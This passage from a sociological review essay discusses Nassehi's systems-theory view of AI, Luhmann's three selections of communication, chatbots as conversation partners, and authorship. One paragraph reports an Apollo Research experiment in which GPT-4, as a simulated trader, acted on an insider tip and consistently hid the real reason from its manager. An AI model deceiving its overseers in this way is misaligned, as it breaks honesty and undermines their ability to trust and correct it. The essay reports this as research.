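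People do not see the world completely either. Shapiro, in *Armin Nassehi*, quotes Nassehi's statement in the book that people would need a "perception-free perception of the world" to check whether consciousness perceives the world correctly. Since nobody has one, people always deal with a doubled reality, though they manage in practice. Shapiro agrees with the premise but objects that it does not justify treating data as a proper explanation of the world, as Nassehi does.

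The passage weakens the common claim that people have direct access to the world while machines have only data. But people can do more to fill gaps in their information. A user who doubts the filter can check the sender's address or phone her colleague, whereas the filter cannot add a third feature to the two it has. AI agents that search the web and run programs can also look for missing information, so the difference is becoming one of degree.

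### A proof as a test case

Mathematics is a harder test of the phrase "pattern recognition" than mail is. A hypothetical example is a language model that solves the invariant subspace problem, a well-known question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a proof that a computer proof checker confirms.

Linear operators transform the vectors of a space. Rotating ordinary space about an axis, for example, leaves every point on the axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace, meaning one that the operator maps into itself. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone. In the imagined case, the model constructs an operator that has none, which would make the answer no.

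Such a proof would raise a difficulty that Nassehi anticipated in his introduction, the "conundrum" of whom to credit with knowledge when intelligent algorithms help produce it. The model would have found the operator, but the people who set it the problem and the proof checker would also have contributed, so the result would be a fair example of distributed intelligence. In science as systems theorists describe it, authorship is secondary, because a correct proof counts as true whoever or whatever found it. Lindemann recalls an earlier work in which Nassehi described how the distinction between true and untrue gives order to messy laboratory work after the fact.

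It is harder to say whether "pattern recognition" would describe what the model did. A defender can argue that mathematics contains many regularities, such as which constructions tend to succeed and how to adapt an idea from one kind of space to another. Relevant examples to learn from include the operators without invariant subspaces that Per Enflo and Charles Read published in the 1980s for other infinite-dimensional spaces. A model that has learned such regularities will propose promising steps far more often than chance, and checking removes the failures. Experienced mathematicians also rely on habits they cannot fully state. On this argument, pattern recognition explains how training on old proofs can help a machine find a new one.

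The case against calling this pattern recognition starts with the spam filter, where the phrase explains much more. The filter relies on a regularity, that prizes go with spam, so we can predict that it will fail when spammers start writing about meetings. A defender would have to name a regularity that implies the imagined operator, and none is obvious. One familiar pattern even suggests the opposite, since every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space of more than one dimension has a nontrivial invariant subspace. Each step of a proof also follows by deduction, not just as a likely continuation of earlier cases, and a proof checker can confirm it without having seen any examples. Anyone who calls this pattern recognition would presumably apply the phrase to any other proof a model might find, and then it would exclude nothing.

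The case against calling this pattern recognition is stronger for a result of this kind. Learned patterns could explain why the model's guesses were good enough to be worth checking, but not why the construction works. Nassehi's own claim is less open to this objection because he applies it to regularities in social life. The working habits of mathematicians are a pattern in that sense, but the operator is not. Anyone extending the term to mathematics would have to say what it rules out. They could predict, for instance, that models will fail at problems whose solutions need a construction unlike anything in the published literature.

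## Whether machines take part in communication

As Dickel points out, the concept of communication in systems theory deliberately leaves open what kind of being takes part. Systems theorists therefore cannot quickly dismiss a chatbot as a participant, even though a conversation seems to need somebody on the other side and most people would say that a chatbot is nobody.

### Luhmann's three selections

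In *Soziale Systeme* (1984), Luhmann described communication as a combination of three selections, each of which picks one possibility out of several. Information is what is said, out of everything that could have been said. Utterance is the choice to say it at this moment and in this form. Understanding means that the recipient distinguishes the information from the utterance, and so treats the message as something that the other side could have put differently or kept back. Luhmann rejected the common picture of communication as moving a thought from one head to another. Someone who shares a thought still has it afterwards, and nobody can compare the thoughts in two heads to check that they match.

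A host who says at eleven o'clock that it is getting late gives his guests information about the time. If they fetch their coats, they have also noticed that he chose to mention it, and have inferred that he wants them to leave. The clock on the wall shows the same time, but the guests don't infer any such wish from it.

The guests may be wrong, since the host may only have been surprised at how quickly the evening had passed. For Luhmann, they have still understood him, because they distinguished what he said from the fact that he said it, and the host can correct them when he sees the coats. Understanding a message is also separate from accepting it, so guests can take a hint and still stay for another glass.

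None of this requires access to another mind. The host and his guests can judge one another only by what each does next. In Dickel's everyday examples, people obey a policewoman directing traffic or cite a scientific author without thinking about the inner life of either.

Luhmann did assume, however, that communication depends on consciousness, because somebody has to hear the words or read the letters. He called this dependence a structural coupling. Anicker (2023), in *Sozialisierte Maschinen* ("Socialized Machines"), uses as his motto Luhmann's remark that the computer was the only alternative to this coupling then in sight, and that the consequences would be incalculable. Luhmann's definition does not require access to other minds, but he did not work out what communication would be like if one side had no mind.

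### One exchange with a chatbot

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister has not invited her to her wedding, and asks whether she should send a present anyway. The chatbot replies that this must hurt, suggests something small with a short card, and adds that a present would keep a reconciliation possible. That last point is the information. The utterance is that the chatbot offers this advice, kindly worded, when it could have asked what had happened between the sisters. If the woman then asks whether the chatbot is only trying to cheer her up, which she would not ask of a table of postal rates, she has distinguished the advice from the reason for giving it. This is understanding, the third selection, and the conversation can continue from her question.

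Her first message did not mention that she was hurt. The chatbot responded to the hurt and so treated the message as more than a question about etiquette. A response of this kind is how understanding, in Luhmann's sense, can be seen. The chatbot can also tell the woman something she had not expected, which a doll cannot do for a child who makes up its answers. This is a reply to the sceptic who says that the program merely continued the text as people in similar conversations have done, and that the woman is like such a child.

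The exchange meets Luhmann's definition, at least from the woman's side, and her mind is enough to supply the consciousness he assumed. The chatbot also makes a selection if this only requires that its reply could have been different and that the next message builds on it. But if a selection requires awareness of the alternatives, nothing in the conversation can show that the chatbot makes one.

An experiment with a trading program makes it harder to treat the machine's utterance as something the reader imagines. The science journalist Sibylle Anderl describes the experiment in *KI 007* (2025), an issue of the magazine Kursbuch about AI agents, which are language models that can use software and pursue a task over time. Researchers at the British non-profit Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. The model received an insider tip and traded on it, although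 management disapproved of insider trading. It consistently left the real reason for the trade out of its reports to its manager.

A manager who took these reports as plain information would be misled. He has to ask why the model mentions some things and omits others, as he would with an employee. The model could have picked up this behaviour from accounts of traders who hid what they had done, so the experiment isn't evidence of a mind. But it does show that people may need, in practice, to distinguish information from utterance when they deal with machines, as they do with other people.

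Baecker (2026) recalls in *Digitalisierung* that Luhmann suspected consciousness might be easier to achieve in a machine than social behaviour. Language models have reversed the expected order, since they converse fluently although nobody has shown that they are conscious.

### Nassehi on machines as partners

Nassehi discusses communicating technology in the chapter "Functioning Technology", but he has not revised the theory of communication to account for it. Dickel finds that Nassehi argues about the structure of society and leaves the underlying social theory essentially unchanged, whereas Baecker and Esposito want to extend it.

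Nassehi's view of people as carriers of information makes it easy to imagine machines in their place. A machine would need to match a person only in the few respects that matter in a given setting, as an automatic checkout matches a cashier. But this is an inference from his theory, and he has been more guarded when speaking about AI directly.

In an April 2024 interview with London Speaker Bureau, an agency for public speakers, Nassehi called AI "as ambivalent as any technology" and pointed out that people had argued in the same way about splitting the atom and television (*Artificial Intelligence, Society and Ethics*, 2024). He attributed AI's wide range of uses to simpler pattern recognition. On this view, AI is another technology of the kind he had described in his book.

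Nassehi is less certain in his editorial for *KI 007*, a year later. He admits that a certain unease runs through the issue, and says that questions of attribution and responsibility connect its essays. He had asked ChatGPT whether it could replace Peter Felixberger, his fellow editor, and it answered that AIs could imitate Felixberger but not replace him. Nassehi comments that this answer might be ironic if ChatGPT had a consciousness, by which he means that it could reflect on itself while dealing with something else. As it is, he takes the answer as merely the correct description of a technology.

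Nassehi expects agents to do routine work in everyday life, "perhaps" with the air of a natural communication partner. The German word he uses for "air", *Anmutung*, refers to the impression something makes, so he is not saying that the agents are partners. He also says that the difference between the technology and a person is shrinking very fast, and that daily use will eventually make it invisible. He compares this to the telephone, which changed people's routines by making them reachable at a distance.

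The comment about irony does not fit well with Luhmann's definition. Readers detect irony when the content of a message conflicts with the way it is expressed. They can detect it in ChatGPT's answer without examining its consciousness, just as they do with a human author. Nassehi could reply that he was describing what ChatGPT does, not how people may read it. That would be consistent, but it would treat communication as something the humans do while the machine supplies the text, a division of roles that Baecker and Esposito want to get beyond.

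### Baecker and Esposito

In 2017 Baecker defined the social process of digitalization as the rapidly growing participation of "intelligent" machines in communication. He put "intelligent" in quotation marks because he meant an intelligence that the other participants perceive and attribute. According to the definition, which Dickel quotes, they perceive and attribute intelligence when the machine's operations make it hard or impossible to trace a clear connection between its input and output.

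The idea comes from cybernetics, where Heinz von Foerster called a machine trivial if its output follows from its input in a fixed way, and non-trivial if the output also depends on internal states that an outsider cannot see. A vending machine is trivial, but a chatbot is non-trivial because its answer to the question about the present would have changed if the woman had mentioned earlier that her sister owed her money. According to Dickel, Luhmann recognized only minds and social systems as non-trivial and largely thought of technology as mechanical.

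Baecker's criterion explains why people start to treat a program as a participant, but it depends heavily on the observer. A small spam filter is trivial to its programmer but mysterious to its user, so it would be "intelligent" only for the user. Unpredictability is also not enough, since people don't treat a roulette wheel as a participant. The program's output must also connect with what someone said.

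In his 2026 book Baecker proposes a criterion that takes this into account. He replaces the Turing test with a "Durkheim test", which he takes from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who named it after Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology. A machine passes if it can fit cooperatively into social systems, including those that involve people. For example, an agent that helps nurses on a ward swap shifts would have to know whom to ask, remember who did a favour last time, and stay out of quarrels. The nurses would not have to mistake it for a colleague. This test is closer than Turing's to what people now want from such systems, although Baecker's brief description does not specify how much cooperation is enough.

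He also distinguishes the intelligence of people and of machines from an intelligence of communication itself. On this view, the advice about the wedding present would make sense partly because of the exchange, in which each message narrows what the next can reasonably be.

Baecker expects a new epoch because he thinks a new medium changes what communication can be. Modern society developed with the printing press, and in his view it will not survive in its present form after the change to computers. So far, the evidence is mixed. The New York judge who fined two lawyers over invented court decisions applied existing rules, which fits Nassehi's view that the old fields absorb the new technology. But the effects of printing took centuries to unfold, and language models have been in general use only since late 2022.

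Esposito, who is less concerned with epochs, shifts the focus from intelligence to communication. This requires, she wrote in 2017, a concept of communication that also covers partners who are not human. In *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* ("Communication with Incomprehensible Machines", 2024), she applies the idea to chatbots. They appear to produce information rather than just retrieve it, since they can answer requests that probably nobody has made before, such as how to get a peanut butter sandwich out of a video recorder. She calls this the behaviour of a competent conversation partner, but says the machines only seem intelligent. Users often do not notice that they are dealing with a bot, and when they do, they usually do not mind.

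Her title refers to two failures of understanding. The critics she cites say that the machines do not understand what they write. People, in turn, often cannot understand how the machines arrived at it. Luhmann's definition makes both failures less surprising, because people who communicate do not have access to one another's thoughts either. The second failure still matters when a bank rejects a loan application. A loan officer can give reasons that the applicant may dispute, even if nobody can verify that they were the officer's real reasons.

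Esposito compares the present alarm with Plato's worries about writing. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato complains that written texts seem to speak intelligently but know nothing, and only repeat themselves when questioned. She thinks he was both quite right and completely wrong, since the trained memory he wanted to protect did disappear. The comparison works well for the fear of losing an ability, but less well for communication. If the woman had consulted a book about her sister, it could not have answered her second question. A chatbot can, so it lacks the defect that, for Plato, separated writing from live speech.

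### Machines that absorb tacit knowledge

Anicker doubts that either Baecker or Nassehi has described the change properly. In his view, Baecker presents it as so radical that the existing concepts no longer apply. Nassehi takes what Anicker calls the theoretically conservative route. He treats digitalization as something functional differentiation has always contained, so he hardly needs to alter the theory. Anicker argues that both approaches obscure the transformation itself.

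Nassehi starts from a problem that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised: a rule cannot prescribe its own application. The staff of a reception centre, for example, have to apply asylum law to particular people, and adding another paragraph to the law would not settle exactly how to apply all the others. They rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that they can use but not fully put into words. Large organizations depend on such skill everywhere, and schools and workplaces pass it on by letting people practise and correcting them.

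Programmers faced the same difficulty until machines could learn from examples. Anicker compares it to teaching children to swim, which would be hopeless if the teacher had to specify the position of each joint at every moment. Teaching works because children can watch, try and fail. In this limited sense, he calls learning machines "socialized".

He distinguishes three ways in which such machines take over tacit knowledge. When they train on labelled examples, as the spam filter did, they learn to apply a known category to new cases. When they look for structure in unlabelled data, they can find groups that nobody has named yet. Language models learned mainly in this way, and Anicker thinks they are good at finding interesting continuations but not at carrying out orders exactly. When a machine learns by trial and reward, people specify only a goal, such as checkmate or profit, and the machine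 finds a strategy.

Anicker therefore disputes that pattern recognition is the social function of AI. The patterns inside a trained network mean nothing to most people, and society uses the output instead, such as a decision to grant or refuse a loan. In his view, learning machines use patterns to imitate human skills, so that organizations depend less on skilled people.

Anicker's objection affects one half of Nassehi's thesis that digital technology makes hidden regularities both visible and usable. Anicker shows that a machine can make them usable while they stay hidden. For example, a bank can act on a pattern among its borrowers that no one at the bank has seen. But the machine still has to find the pattern before it can imitate the skill, so Anicker has explained what pattern recognition is for without showing that the machine does something other than recognize patterns.

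His account also shifts the discussion away from whether machines are partners in communication. A program that marks asylum files as urgent does not converse with anyone, yet officials, applicants and courts all base their next steps on its selection. If it replaces the judgement of an experienced clerk, it may alter communication more than a chatbot that gives wedding advice.

### Interfaces, and a reply for Nassehi

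Dickel accepts that systems theorists can easily describe communicating machines, but he thinks this ease should make them suspicious. People and machines look alike in the theory because it describes both only as processors of information. He wants to know how they came to look alike in society.

Nassehi argues that people had already got used to meeting one another as text on a screen or as a voice from a loudspeaker. Chatbots work only where people already chat. Users must be willing to let typed words represent them and to read other people's typed words as coming from a person. It then makes no technical difference whether there is a body behind the screen. Someone who asks Amazon's voice assistant Alexa a question in the kitchen hears a named character reply and does not notice the distant data centres that produce the answer.

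Dickel also draws on Luhmann's history of media. As writing and then printing spread, only beings who could in principle be authors still counted without question as social actors. Trees, animals and spirits no longer did. Language models can write, so by that standard they have a stronger claim to be social actors than anything else that is not human. On Dickel's account, this claim depends less on the nature of machines than on the fact that society had reduced participation to producing text.

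A defender of Nassehi can answer that his method is to ask what made a society receptive to a technology, and that the habit of chatting is a good example of such a condition. Nassehi could add that the reduction began long before screens, with forms, tickets and tax returns that recorded only a few relevant details about people. An application form in 1900, for example, already left out the applicant's tone of voice.

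This is a good reply to the charge that Nassehi ignores how people became comparable with machines, but it does not address differences between interfaces. The woman with the uninvited present might have cried on the telephone, where a friend would have heard it, but the text box transmitted only her question. Chatbots can now also speak and listen, as Esposito notes, so researchers could put the same request to the same model by voice and in writing and compare the replies. Dickel's account gives them a reason to do so, though Nassehi's is too general to suggest what they would find.

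### Who answers for the text

People who take part in a conversation normally have to answer for what they say, but a machine can take part without being answerable, for example in academic writing. Zeppelin University's *AI and the Problem of Authorship in Academic Writing* (2025) reports on a workshop in Bielefeld at which the sociologist Florian Muhle argued that authorship still matters in the age of AI. In his view, authorship serves to make writing credible and to ensure that someone is responsible for it.

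Suppose a researcher has a language model draft part of an article, and a reader discovers that it misreports an experiment. If the reader asks the model about the mistake, it will probably produce an apology and a better version. But the model cannot retract the article and has no career that would suffer, so the journal will write to the researcher. Luhmann's three selections can all be present in the reader's exchange with the model, even though the model cannot be held accountable for what it wrote.

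In the *KI 007* editorial, Nassehi writes that attributing things to "the" human being "was always a stopgap". Authors have always depended on teachers, editors and other people's books, and a single name on the cover hides their contributions. He thinks AI shows this more plainly than any theorist has. In the same issue, the photographer Olaf Unverzart sets his own pictures beside ones that ChatGPT generated from brief descriptions of them, which Nassehi calls a catastrophe of attribution.

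He and Muhle need not disagree, because readers can use the name on a text to know whom to hold responsible even if the name poorly explains how the text came about. Nassehi himself ends the editorial by assuring readers that a human wrote it.
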